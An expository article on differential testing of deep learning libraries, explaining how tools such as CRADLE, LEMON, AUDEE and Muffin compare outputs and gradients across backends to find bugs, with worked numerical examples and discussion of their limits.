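# Differential Testing of Deep Learning Libraries with Generated Models, Compared with Unit Testing of Layers

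## How deep learning libraries compute and how they are tested

Differential testing looks for bugs in deep learning libraries, the software that builds, trains and runs neural networks, by running the same model through two or more libraries that should compute the same thing and comparing the results. The best-known libraries are PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Their developers rely mainly on unit tests, short programs that each check one small piece of code, such as a single layer or mathematical function. Running a whole model takes longer than running one layer, and a wrong result is harder to trace to its cause, so testing whole models is worthwhile only if it exposes bugs that tests of single layers miss.

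### Models, training and backends

A neural network, or model, is a set of connected layers. Each layer takes an array of numbers, applies one kind of calculation to it and passes the result on. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights over an image, and a pooling layer shrinks the image, for example by keeping the largest value in each small patch. The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a model of n layers as a composition of functions, F = l₁ ∘ l₂ ∘ … ∘ lₙ, with weights that training can change. Many models also branch and rejoin, so testers usually describe them as graphs of layers. The same type of layer recurs with different weights, and a single run can involve many calculations. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) reports 781 calls to library functions in one run of an image classifier.

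Training adjusts the weights step by step. In the forward calculation, the library passes an input through the layers to get an output. It then computes the loss, a number that measures how far this output is from the desired one. In the backward calculation, it works back from the loss through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Finally, it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

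For example, suppose a model has one weight, w = 2, and multiplies its input by w. For the input 3, the output is 6. If the desired output is 5 and the loss is the squared difference, the loss is 1. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 5) × 3 = 6, so increasing w would increase the loss. Subtracting one hundredth of the gradient lowers w to 1.94. A trained model needs only the forward calculation to make predictions, so a bug in the backward code affects only models trained after the bug appears.

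Developers describe the model in a framework such as PyTorch. A compiler may then rewrite the model's graph to make it faster, and a hardware library such as Nvidia's cuDNN does the arithmetic on a particular chip. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the compiler drops a redundant reshaping step and turns a convolution into a matrix multiplication. The code that runs a layer can therefore depend on the operations around it.

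Some frameworks, such as Keras, are front ends that pass a user's model to a backend, the library that does the calculations. In 2019 the available backends for Keras were TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK and an older library called Theano. Users could switch backends without rewriting the model, so testers could get several implementations of the same model with little extra work. CRADLE was the first tool to use this for testing by comparing backends.

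### Why the correct output is usually unknown

A test oracle is whatever determines if a test result is right or wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the general problem as distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. This is harder in deep learning, as Pham and colleagues show with the example of a model that classifies handwritten digits and receives an image of a 1. Because the model is imperfect, it might output 7 on a correct library, and 9 or, by accident, 1 on a faulty one. A tester therefore cannot use the image's label to tell which library is right. The tester would need the output that the model's layers and weights mathematically imply, which nobody can work out by hand for a model of any substantial size.

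Even two correct libraries rarely agree to the last digit. Models commonly store their numbers in float32, a format that keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Suppose two correct programs add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in different orders. The first program adds from left to right, so the first two numbers cancel and the sum is 1. The second starts with the last two numbers, whose exact sum is −99,999,999. That has one digit too many for float32, so it is rounded to −100,000,000 and the final sum is 0.

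Libraries choose the order of additions for speed, and the order varies with the hardware. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021, updated January 2026) does not guarantee bit-for-bit equality between releases, between a CPU and a GPU, or even between an item computed in a batch and the same item computed alone. Functions such as exp, log and tanh also introduce variation. The standards group Data APIs specifies their values only for certain boundary cases and otherwise asks for an approximation, which each library may compute in its own way.

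There is a limit to the damage. Zhan, Hu and colleagues, in *When AllClose Fails* (2025), give the textbook bound for a sum of n numbers in any order: to a first approximation the error is at most

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u, the largest relative error of a single operation, is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ for float32. For 15,000 numbers this comes to 0.18% of the total of their absolute values. That sounds small, but where positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the total of the absolute values can be thousands of times larger than the sum itself. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *The sum() function is inaccurate when the CPU evaluates the float32 type*, a user reported a sum of about 15,000 values that came to 0.01799 on a GPU and 0.01810 on a CPU, a gap of 0.6%. A reply put the imprecision down to ordinary float32 rounding. For whole models, Pham and colleagues found that the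 outputs of Theano and CNTK always differed slightly, by amounts from 10⁻⁵ to less than 10⁻¹⁰.

### Unit tests as library developers write them

Library developers mostly avoid the oracle problem by testing pieces small enough to have known answers, and they allow for rounding by accepting any result within a tolerance. Jia, Zhong and Huang, in *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries* (2021), reproduce a typical test from Keras. It gives the mean-squared-error function six true values (1, 9, 2, −5, −2, 6) and six predictions (4, 8, 12, 8, 1, 3). The squared differences add up to 297, so their mean is 49.5. The test passes if Keras returns 49.5 to within 0.001. TensorFlow 1.15 had 4,611 Python test methods containing 37,648 such assertions.

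The tolerance usually has two parts. The comparison function in PyTorch's *torch.testing* accepts a result if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|.

For float32, the default absolute tolerance (atol) is 10⁻⁵ and the default relative tolerance (rtol) is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The check therefore allows an error of about 0.00014 when the expected value is 100, and about 0.00001, or 0.1% of the value, when it is 0.01. The two sums from the forum would fail this check because they differ by 0.00011, about eleven times the allowed error.

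*A Study of Oracle Approximations in Testing Deep Learning Libraries* (Nejadgholi and Yang, 2019) examined approximate checks in the tests of four libraries and found that developers often had to revise them. According to Jia and colleagues, who cite the study's figures, between 5% and 24% of test cases checked a result against a range. Of the later changes to these checks, 58% replaced the code under test or the expected result, 23% switched to a different assertion and 18% tightened or loosened the threshold. Zhan and colleagues say that developers usually set tolerances by experience or by number type. They describe a user of Hugging Face's Transformers library who noticed that the training loss changed with the batch size. In 2021 people attributed this to rounding, but the cause was a bug in how the library accumulated gradients, which remained until 2024.

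PyTorch keeps a record for each operator, called an OpInfo, which lists sample inputs, supported number types and tolerances. Generic test templates use these records to generate thousands of tests, so developers don't have to write one by hand for every operator, number type and chip. The record can also name a reference implementation, so ordinary unit tests can already compare one library with another, one function at a time. An older PyTorch guide to writing tests shows the entry for the function asinh, which points to the equivalent function in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. A generic test then runs both on the same inputs in double precision, with about 16 digits, because NumPy computes many functions that way internally and a less precise run might fail only because of the difference in precision.

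Gradients have a check of their own, and it needs no expected value. The test nudges the input x of a function f up and down by a small amount h and computes

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h,

the average slope between the two points. The backward code should give nearly the same number. In the one-weight model above, with h = 0.001, the loss is 1.006009 at w = 2.001 and 0.994009 at w = 1.999, and the formula gives 6, as the backward calculation did. For a function with many inputs, the default method in PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) nudges each input in turn, builds a full table of slopes and compares it entry by entry with the backward results. This is slow, so PyTorch also offers a fast mode that nudges all the inputs at once in a random direction and compares a single number.

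The source code of an older version of PyTorch sets h to 10⁻⁶ and warns that the check will probably fail at less than double precision. Just above 1, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so h spans only about eight of them and rounding distorts the slope. Passing in double precision is little evidence that the code is free of errors specific to float32. The check also doesn't test whether the forward code computes the right function. If it computes the wrong one and the backward code differentiates that function correctly, the check still passes.

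To measure how many bugs tests like these catch, Jia and colleagues made small faulty changes to TensorFlow, Keras and Theano, one at a time, and ran the libraries' own test suites on the resulting 1,545 versions. The tests caught around 60% of the faults in files that a test directly targets. More than 60% of those were caught because the program raised an exception. Comparing numbers caught fewer, and the tests missed wrong values more often than wrong program logic. They also missed more than half of the faults in files that the targeted code only calls. These figures may well overstate how many bugs the tests catch, since the experimenters changed only Python lines that the tests execute and did not change TensorFlow's C++ core.

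For some of the surviving faults, adding unit tests may be a simpler remedy than running whole models. One fault flipped the default value of an argument and escaped because the tests always set that argument explicitly, so one more unit test that used the default might have caught it. Running whole models may still be worthwhile, especially as the three libraries had very few tests of larger assemblies with any assertions in them.

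### Differential testing and the two choices behind every tool

The idea of using disagreement as the oracle is older than deep learning libraries. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described how he and his colleagues at the computer maker Digital tested C compilers. They generated programs at random, fed each one to several compilers, and looked for cases where the results differed or a compiler crashed or never finished. Each difference was a possible bug that a person still had to examine. McKeeman saw the method as a way to use computer time in place of the human effort of designing tests and judging their results.

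Much of McKeeman's paper concerns the quality of the test inputs, which he ranked on seven levels. Random characters, at the bottom, rarely got past the first stage of a compiler. Programs that obeyed the rules of C and ran without error reached much deeper code. At the top level, the generator filled in a partly written program so that the tests would resemble real ones. Generated models face the same problem, because if the array sizes of two layers do not match, the library reports an error and little of its other code runs. McKeeman also ran into false alarms. The C standard leaves some behaviour to each compiler, so he filtered out tests that depended on it, and he hid rounding differences by printing only a few significant digits. Developers were not always grateful for bug reports from random programs, and a typical reply was "Nobody would do that".

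Differential testing can compare two implementations from the same project. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) describes how engineers at Google run the same input through two versions of the same software. Similarly, a check in PyTorch's *torch.library* (2022) runs a user-written operator in the ordinary way and again through PyTorch's compiler, then compares the outputs and gradients.

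Every test of a library therefore embodies two separate choices: what it runs, and what it compares the result with.

| What the test runs | What it compares the result with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One loss function | A value calculated by hand | Keras's test of mean squared error |
| One operator | Another library's version | PyTorch's asinh against NumPy's |
| The gradient of one function | A slope from two nearby points | PyTorch's gradient check |
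| One operator | The same operator after compilation | PyTorch's check for user-written operators |
| A whole model | The same model on another backend | CRADLE, by Pham and colleagues |

Unlike the Keras unit test, a tool like CRADLE both runs whole models and compares results between libraries. If it finds bugs that the unit test missed, the comparison may account for all of them, since it works just as well for a single layer. To isolate the effect of the model, an experiment has to run the same layers on the same libraries with the same thresholds, once connected in a model and once individually.

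## Trials with existing models and altered copies of them

The first three tools to compare libraries by running whole models appeared in 2019 and 2020, and later work built on them. CRADLE ran models already trained for practical tasks. LEMON made altered copies of such models, and AUDEE also altered the inputs and the settings of each layer.

### CRADLE's trained models and three backends

Pham and colleagues collected 30 trained models and 11 matching datasets for CRADLE. Thirteen classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The others include models that read handwritten digits, steer a car from a dashboard camera, recognise dog breeds and play Go. The researchers ran the models on 15 versions of Keras, with TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano as backends. They treated the Keras code that passes a model to a library as part of the backend, so bugs there counted as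 backend bugs.

CRADLE tests only the forward calculation of trained models. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two correct libraries could train the same model differently. For each model, CRADLE feeds the same inputs to every backend, records any crash and compares the outputs of each pair of backends.

Deciding which differences matter is hard because no single limit suits every model. Pham and colleagues contrast a digit classifier, whose average confidence in its first choice is 95%, with a Go-playing model whose average is 60%. A fall of 15 percentage points would rarely change the first model's answer but might well change the second's. Comparing overall accuracy can miss differences because errors on different images can cancel out. The dog-breed model put the right breed first for 29.9% of images on both TensorFlow and CNTK, even though a bug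 in the CNTK backend made the two disagree about individual images.

CRADLE instead measures how close each backend comes to the true answer for each input, and then compares the two backends. For classifiers the measure is D_CLASS. A classifier ranks the possible labels by its confidence in them. If the true label is in place r, the backend's score is

score = 2⁵⁻ʳ if r ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.

D_CLASS is the absolute difference between the two backends' scores. In one test, an ImageNet classifier received a photograph of a petri dish. On TensorFlow the model ranked "petri dish" first, which scores 2⁴ = 16. On CNTK it ranked "analog clock" first and left "petri dish" out of the top five, which scores 0. D_CLASS is therefore 16, the largest possible value. If CNTK had ranked "petri dish" third, its score would have been 4 and D_CLASS would have been 12.

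Pham and colleagues set the threshold at 8. This flags an input if only one backend ranks the true label first, or if one ranks it second and the other leaves it out of the top five. The threshold misses a drop from second place to fifth, which scores 8 − 1 = 7. It also misses any image whose true label is outside the top five on both backends, even if the backends choose completely different wrong labels.

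D_CLASS does not work for models that output a quantity, such as a steering angle. For these, CRADLE computes each backend's error, the mean absolute difference between its outputs and the true values, and then

D_MAD = |error A − error B| / (error A + error B).

If the true steering angle is 0 radians and the model outputs 0.4 on one backend and −0.1 on the other, the errors are 0.4 and 0.1, so D_MAD is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. D_MAD reaches the threshold of 0.2 when one backend's error is 1.5 times the other's.

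This measure has a serious weakness because it compares the sizes of the errors and ignores their direction. If the correct steering angle is zero and the two backends output +0.4 and −0.4 radians, they would turn the car about 23 degrees in opposite directions, but D_MAD would be zero because both errors are 0.4. The measure can also exaggerate trivial differences. Errors of 0.0002 and 0.0001 radians give a D_MAD of 0.33, well above the threshold.

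CRADLE flagged a pair of backends as inconsistent on a model if their outputs differed by more than the threshold on even one input. Pham and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most inconsistencies without false alarms. They checked the choice by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the models. However, all the models came from the same collection, so the thresholds might do worse on other kinds of models.

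### From 361 inconsistencies to 12 bugs

CRADLE found 361 inconsistencies, but many were repeats, since the same bug can persist through several versions of Keras. It identifies repeats by comparing the distribution of distances over a dataset. On the image classifier Xception, for instance, the D_CLASS between TensorFlow and CNTK was 16 for 10 of 5,000 images, between 8 and 15 for another 202, and zero for 4,456. The distribution was identical in two successive versions of Keras, so CRADLE counted the inconsistency once. Removing all the repeats left 104 unique inconsistencies, which affected 28 of the 30 models.

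The next task is to find the layer responsible. A difference that arises in one layer passes to the next and may grow on the way, so the layer with the largest difference is not necessarily at fault. CRADLE therefore looks for a sudden increase. For each layer L it computes δ(L), the mean absolute difference between the two backends' outputs from that layer, and then the rate of growth

R(L) = (δ(L) − δ_in) / (δ_in + 10⁻⁷),

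where δ_in is the largest difference among the layers that feed into L. The small constant prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer receives inputs that differ by 0.0001 and returns outputs that differ by 0.02. Its R is about 199. If the next layer raises the difference from 0.02 to 0.03, its δ is larger but its R is only 0.5, so the first layer is the better suspect.

CRADLE highlights the quarter of the layers with the highest R, and a person then has to find the bug. Pham and colleagues used its maps to trace the 104 unique inconsistencies to seven bugs, which took one to two hours per bug. For four of the seven, the first highlighted layer called the function that developers later fixed. For a fifth, the faulty function was among those highlighted, and for the other two, the highlighted layers were only related to the fix.

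| Source of the disagreement | Affected backends | Models affected | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values | CNTK | 11 | 2 |
| Padding around the edge of an image | TensorFlow, Theano | 15 | 2 |
| Average pooling | Theano | 3 | 1 |
| Organization of a convolution's weights | CNTK, Theano | 18 | 2 |

The pooling bug came from a small mistake. An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of an image with its mean. At the edge of the image, a patch may include zeros added as padding, and in some cases Keras's code for Theano included these zeros in the mean. A patch with two real values, 6 and 8, and two padding zeros would then give 3.5 instead of 7. As a result, the classifier InceptionV3 running on Theano labelled a photograph of a groom as an Indian elephant.

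This mistake was in Keras's interface to Theano, and the batch normalization error in the petri dish example was in its interface to CNTK. CRADLE may have had fewer bugs to find in the most widely used numerical code in TensorFlow or cuDNN.

Pham and colleagues also investigated 86 crashes in 1,173 runs, after excluding those they expected because an old version did not support a model. The crashes came from five bugs, often involving arrays of the wrong shape. Three affected Keras on every backend and two affected a particular backend. These five and the seven inconsistency bugs bring the total to 12.

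The tests shipped with Keras caught none of the 12. This is weaker evidence for running whole models than it seems, because developers normally release a version only after its tests pass, so almost any bug that remains in a release is one the tests missed. The result also doesn't separate the effect of running whole models from that of comparing backends. Running a single pooling layer on both Theano and TensorFlow, with padding turned on, might have exposed the same mistake.

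Detection and localization usually took less than five minutes per model, but extracting the outputs took nearly ten hours for one model with over 1,000 layers.

### LEMON's altered copies

Popular models repeat many of the same layers in similar arrangements. Pham and colleagues suggested altering models to find more bugs, and Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020) put the idea into practice with LEMON, described in *Deep Learning Library Testing via Effective Model Generation*. They started from 12 existing models, which they called seeds. Ten classify images and two predict sequences, one of which is a series of stock prices. They altered the seeds to reach library code that the original models did not use, or to use familiar code in new ways.

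LEMON has two groups of mutation rules. Whole-layer rules add, copy or remove a layer, swap two layers, or remove or replace an activation function, the simple function a model applies to a layer's output. Within-layer rules change only the weights, by adding random noise, shuffling some of the weights, reversing their signs or setting them to zero.

Changing whole layers can easily break a model. If a pooling layer shrinks an image from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 and LEMON removes it, the next layer receives an array of the wrong size. LEMON avoids this by adding or removing only layers whose input and output have the same shape, and by swapping only layers with matching shapes. This restriction keeps most altered models runnable, but it also preserves much of the seed's structure, because layers that change the shape of the data, including many convolution and pooling layers, stay where they were.

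The altered model is usually a poor classifier, but this does not undermine the test, because two correct libraries should agree on a poor model's output as closely as on a good one's. LEMON measures disagreement with D_MAD, which still uses the true labels, but only as a common reference point for measuring both backends.

Because the number of possible alterations is enormous, LEMON searches for those that increase disagreement. It repeats four steps:

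1. Choose a model from a pool that initially contains the seed, favouring models that it has chosen less often.
2. Choose a mutation rule, favouring rules that have often increased disagreement but sometimes trying others.
3. Apply the rule and run the new model on all the backends.
4. Add the new model to the pool if its disagreement is at least as large as that of the model it came from.

If the search raised D_MAD from 0.1 to 0.7, for example, one backend's error would go from about 1.2 times the other's to about 5.7 times. With its threshold of 0.2, CRADLE would flag only the second value.

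Differences caused by rounding usually stay small, whereas a suitable model can amplify the effects of a real bug. The search therefore looks for large disagreements, which are easier to separate from harmless noise. This works less well when two libraries deliberately implement a layer differently, because the search can amplify that difference just as readily.

The code repository *LEMON* describes five experiments on 20 releases of TensorFlow, Theano, CNTK and MXNet, another deep learning library. The researchers generated 100 altered models from each seed and compared the backends on 1,500 inputs. They found 24 new bugs in the latest releases. A later study, *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sorts these bugs into 13 inconsistencies, six function implementation errors, four NaN bugs and one case of slow execution.

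Wang and colleagues also compared LEMON with the original models and with models altered without guidance. LEMON found more distinct bugs and inconsistencies than either, and it produced larger disagreements. Its search selects for large disagreements, so the extra bugs are better evidence that the guidance helps. However, the comparison used only whole models, so it did not test whether single layers with equally varied weights and inputs would have done as well.

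### What AUDEE added

*Audee* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2020) appeared in the same year as LEMON and altered things that LEMON left fixed. It began with seven models that together used 25 common functions for building layers. Four of the models process images, and three are recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time. The tool compared TensorFlow with CNTK, Theano and PyTorch, and CNTK with Theano. PyTorch was not a Keras backend, so a separate program, MMdnn, translated the models for it.

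AUDEE also used a simpler definition, under which two libraries are inconsistent if they give different labels to the same input, whatever the true label is. This catches cases that D_CLASS misses because both libraries are badly wrong, but it misses large changes in confidence that leave the predicted label unchanged.

The first kind of alteration changes a layer's settings, which Guo and colleagues call parameters. For a convolution, these include the size of the grid of weights, the number of pixels the grid moves at each step (the stride) and the padding. AUDEE combines permitted values at random and sometimes includes invalid ones on purpose. For example, a grid of size zero crashed TensorFlow, which should have rejected it with a clear error. Changing settings alone produced 542 inconsistencies across the four pairs of libraries, from 3,500 altered models.

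The second kind of alteration concerns weights and inputs. Guo and colleagues took 20 altered copies of each seed on which the libraries had agreed, and looked for weights or inputs that would make them disagree. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that treats candidate inputs or weights as a population. In each round AUDEE

1. measures the disagreement that each candidate causes just before the model's final answer,
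2. keeps the candidates with the most disagreement,
3. combines pairs of them at random, number by number, and
4. adds random noise to some of the results to make the next population.

In one example, TensorFlow and Theano both classified a handwritten 2 correctly, and their outputs differed by 0.01. After AUDEE altered the image, the difference rose to 0.89 and Theano's answer changed to 4. Altering the weights as well raised the difference to 1.95.

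Across all pairs of libraries, altering only the inputs produced 104 inconsistencies, altering only the weights produced 353, and altering both produced 822. Altering settings produced another 542, for a total of 1,821. Guo and colleagues counted each new set of weights as a new model, so one bug could account for hundreds of inconsistencies. The totals are also a poor guide to which library was most reliable. Only 57 inconsistencies involved PyTorch, but MMdnn could not translate four of the seven seeds for PyTorch.

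AUDEE has a separate search for NaN, which often arises when a number becomes too large to store. Softmax, a function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. In float32 the exponential of 89 is too large, so the computer stores infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN. Programmers can avoid this by subtracting the largest score from every score first. AUDEE tries to provoke such failures by making the gap between the largest and smallest values in a layer's output as wide as possible.

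Guo and colleagues compared this search with TensorFuzz, an earlier tool that varies only a model's inputs. On 60 altered models in TensorFlow, AUDEE produced a NaN in about 45 and TensorFuzz in about 32, on average over five runs. AUDEE changed the weights as well as the inputs, which may explain part of the gap. A NaN can be the correct result of an extreme calculation, so neither figure is a count of bugs.

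### Finding the guilty setting

AUDEE's localization method addresses two weaknesses in CRADLE's. If CRADLE always highlights the top quarter of the layers, it flags 40 layers in a model of 158, however few are faulty. A correct layer may also have a high R because of what an earlier faulty layer passed on. AUDEE uses the same R to find the first layer whose value exceeds 1,000, then changes that layer's settings one at a time. It puts each changed layer in its own model and uses the genetic algorithm to try to restore the disagreement. If R stays below 2, the original setting was a cause. AUDEE then changes that setting in the full model, so that the layer no longer disturbs later layers, and looks for the next suspect layer.

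In the image classifier ResNet-20, a convolution had an R of about two million between TensorFlow and CNTK. Changing its padding reduced R to 0.395, and changing its stride from 2 to 1 reduced it to 0.346. The disagreement therefore required both original settings, so a person could look for the code that handled that combination. For this type of model, AUDEE named about two combinations of layer and setting on average, while CRADLE's rule highlighted 18 of 71 layers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because CRADLE's users could choose a stricter threshold.

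The procedure runs a suspect layer alone, which makes sense only if a layer that fails inside a model can also fail outside it. For such bugs, testing a whole model would help by supplying the combination of settings, weights and inputs that triggers the fault.

Localization reduced the 1,821 inconsistencies to 151 distinct combinations of layer and setting. Guo and colleagues read the source code behind each one and attributed 68 to bugs and 83 to legitimate differences in implementation. One bug was in CNTK's depthwise convolution, which should process each channel of an image, such as red, green or blue, separately. With uneven padding, CNTK used only the first channel.

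Whether a difference between libraries counts as a bug is partly a matter of judgement. When the amount of padding is odd, TensorFlow puts the extra row or column on the bottom or right, while Theano requires equal padding on both sides. Guo and colleagues classed this as an implementation difference. Pham and colleagues had counted a closely related padding difference as two of CRADLE's seven inconsistency bugs, partly because developers of several models had added workarounds for it.

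AUDEE found 26 distinct bugs: 13 crashes, eight NaN bugs and five inconsistencies. Nine were in Keras, eight in TensorFlow, four each in CNTK and Theano, and one in PyTorch. The manual analysis took more than 224 hours of work. A crash or a NaN is visible in a single library, so most of these bugs could have been found without comparing libraries. Some could also have been found without a whole model. For example, a convolution with a grid of size zero can crash on its own, so a single-layer test with that setting would have found the problem.

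### Reruns on other models and newer libraries

The choice of libraries has since changed. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven libraries one function at a time, but did not include CNTK or Theano. The bug counts from 2019 and 2020 are therefore a poor guide to how many bugs the same tools would find now. Two later studies ran the tools again under different conditions.

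*Generation-based Differential Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* (2023) ran CRADLE, LEMON and AUDEE for an hour each on older libraries, including CNTK and Theano, with starting models for images, text and speech. The results depended heavily on the starting model. CRADLE found no bugs with the text models, and AUDEE found some with one starting model but none with two others. The tests also lacked variety. The study measured the distance between two models as the number of operators that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other, and the average distance was zero for most sets of tests.

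That measure ignores the weights, so two copies of a model count as identical even if a within-layer rule has changed every weight in one. An hour is also short for LEMON, whose full set of experiments takes more than 48 hours. Dependence on the starting model is a stronger criticism, because CRADLE doesn't alter its models and LEMON can add only layers that leave the shape of the data unchanged.

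Mu and colleagues ran CRADLE and LEMON on newer libraries, including TensorFlow 2.10, PyTorch 1.13 and MindSpore 2.2. They used 23 models, 11 of them new to this kind of testing, for tasks such as detecting objects on the road. CRADLE found nothing. LEMON reported two NaN bugs and two crashes but no inconsistencies, and only one of the NaN reports proved to be a real bug. They could not rerun AUDEE because its code was not public.

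Before the experiment, Mu and colleagues checked that the original models gave outputs within 0.0001 of each other on the different libraries. CRADLE runs these models unaltered, so it was almost certain to find hardly any disagreement. LEMON's result is more informative because LEMON could amplify small differences over 100 rounds of mutation.

Mu and colleagues also expected D_MAD to raise many false alarms on the newer kinds of model, so for those they used the growth in disagreement from one layer to the next. They reported a possible bug when this growth exceeded 1,000. CRADLE had used almost the same quantity, but only to locate a bug after finding an inconsistency.

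Their tests of individual mutation rules show another drawback of altering models. Some altered models crash or produce numbers too large to store even though the library is correct, which can waste a tester's time. Changing a layer's settings, one of AUDEE's main methods, caused such failures in 36.3% of the models. Removing a layer under LEMON's rule caused them in 15.9%, and adding random noise to the weights in 30.9%.

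The rules also differed greatly in how much disagreement they produced. Between MindSpore and PyTorch, the average difference was 409 after adding layers, 0.5 after shuffling weights and 0.3 after removing layers. Mu and colleagues conclude that changing the structure works better than changing the weights, but this does not hold for every rule, since removing layers produced a smaller difference than shuffling weights. They also measured the absolute difference, which tends to grow with the size of the outputs. They found that repeatedly adding layers to one model pushed its outputs to around 10³⁶, so part of the apparent advantage of adding layers may come from larger outputs rather than bugs.

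## Trials with models generated from scratch, with gradients compared

The layers that CRADLE, LEMON and AUDEE could test depended largely on the models they started from, and CRADLE and LEMON could not find bugs in the code that trains a model. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2022) address both limits with Muffin, a tool that builds new models layer by layer and compares the outputs, losses and gradients that different libraries produce when training them.

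### Drawing a graph and choosing the layers

Models built by stacking layers at random usually fail to run. An addition layer, for example, needs at least two inputs of the same shape. Muffin therefore generates the connections between layers first, then assigns a type to each layer.

Muffin starts by drawing a graph in which each point is a layer and each arrow shows where that layer's output goes. It chooses between two templates with equal probability. One is a chain with skips, a line of layers in which extra arrows may jump over some of them. The other is a row of cells, each of which is a small random graph. Gu and colleagues took both templates from research on the automatic design of neural networks. Practical models such as ResNet repeat the same cell many times, but Muffin's cells can all differ because the goal is variety rather than accuracy. In the experiments, a chain had up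 to 30 points and a row had up to five cells.

Muffin then works through the graph from input to output. If one arrow leads to a point, it chooses a layer that takes a single input, such as a convolution. If several arrows do, it chooses a layer that combines inputs, such as addition or concatenation, which joins arrays end to end. Within each group it favours layers that it has rarely used. A type of layer that it has already chosen c times gets the score

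s = 1 / (c + 1),

and the probability of choosing it is its score divided by the sum of the scores in its group. A type that Muffin has never chosen is thus ten times as likely to come up as one it has chosen nine times.

Suppose the graph is the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 with a skip from 1 to 3, and only five types of layer are available.

| Type of layer | Inputs | Times chosen so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
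| Convolution | One | 3 | 1/4 |
| Average pooling | One | 1 | 1/2 |
| ReLU | One | 0 | 1 |
| Addition | Several | 1 | 1/2 |
| Concatenation | Several | 0 | 1 |

ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Muffin would fill in the graph as follows:

1. No arrow leads to layer 1, so it becomes the input layer. It receives a 28 × 28 image.
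2. Layer 2 has one input. The scores in the single-input group add up to 1.75, so the probabilities are 14% for convolution, 29% for average pooling and 57% for ReLU. Suppose Muffin draws average pooling, which shrinks the image to 14 × 14. The score of average pooling then falls to 1/3.
3. Layer 3 has two inputs, from layers 1 and 2. Concatenation has a probability of two thirds and addition one third. Suppose Muffin draws addition. The inputs have different shapes, so Muffin picks a common shape at random, say 20 × 20, and inserts reshaping layers to bring both inputs to it.
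4. Layer 4 has one input. The single-input scores now add up to 1.58, so the probability of ReLU has risen to 63%. Suppose Muffin draws it. No arrow leaves this layer, so Muffin adds a last reshaping step to give the output the size that the task requires, such as ten numbers for ten kinds of digit.

Keras builds the finished model and can run it on TensorFlow, Theano or CNTK.

### Comparing each stage of training

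CRADLE's measures depend on how close a trained model's output is to the true answer, so they mean little for a model that has not learned anything. Muffin instead records the loss and every layer's output and gradient on each library. It leaves out random layers such as dropout, which sets some values to zero by chance.

To compare two arrays X and Y, Muffin takes the largest difference between corresponding elements:

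D(X, Y) = max |xₘ − yₘ|.

If a layer outputs (1.0, 2.0, 3.0) on one library and (1.0, 2.3, 3.1) on another, D is 0.3. CRADLE's method for locating bugs used the average difference, which can hide an isolated error. If one value in 10,000 is wrong by 1, the average difference is 0.0001, but D is 1.

Muffin applies D with two limits, a threshold t = 0.15 and a much smaller value ε = 0.00001:

- **Forward calculation:** Muffin flags a layer if its outputs differ by more than t while the outputs of every layer that feeds into it differ by less than ε.
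- **Loss calculation:** Muffin flags the loss function if the losses or their gradients differ by more than t while the model's final outputs differ by less than ε.
- **Backward calculation:** Muffin flags a layer if its gradients differ by more than t while the gradients of every layer it feeds into differ by less than ε. For the last layer, the loss function takes the place of the next layer.

These rules locate where a disagreement begins. In the forward calculation, for example, Muffin flags a layer only if it magnifies the difference by a factor of at least 15,000.

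A two-layer model illustrates the rules. The first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs 3 and 2 with weights 2 and −3, which gives 0, and the second applies ReLU. The loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the desired output of 1. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but it is undefined at 0, where the function has a corner. Suppose library A uses a slope of 0 there and library B uses 1.

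| Stage | Library A | Library B | D | D at the neighbouring layer | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Forward, ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Gradient of the loss | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Backward, ReLU | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Backward, weights | 0 and 0 | −6 and −4 | 6 | 2 | No |

The gradient of the loss is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. Library A multiplies it by 0 at the ReLU layer and library B multiplies it by 1. Each library then multiplies the result by the inputs 3 and 2 to get the gradients of the two weights. The disagreement is largest at the weights, but Muffin correctly flags only the ReLU layer, where the disagreement started.

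The difference affects training. If each library subtracts one hundredth of the gradient from the weights, library A leaves them at 2 and −3, while library B changes them to 2.06 and −2.96. For the same inputs, the model's output is then still 0 on library A but 0.26 on library B.

The condition on neighbouring layers can make Muffin miss a bug altogether. Suppose the outputs of one layer differ by 0.001, and a bug in the next layer raises the difference to 13. Muffin does not flag the first layer because 0.001 is below t, and it does not flag the faulty layer because 0.001 is above ε. It cannot flag the layer after that either, because that layer's inputs already differ by 13.

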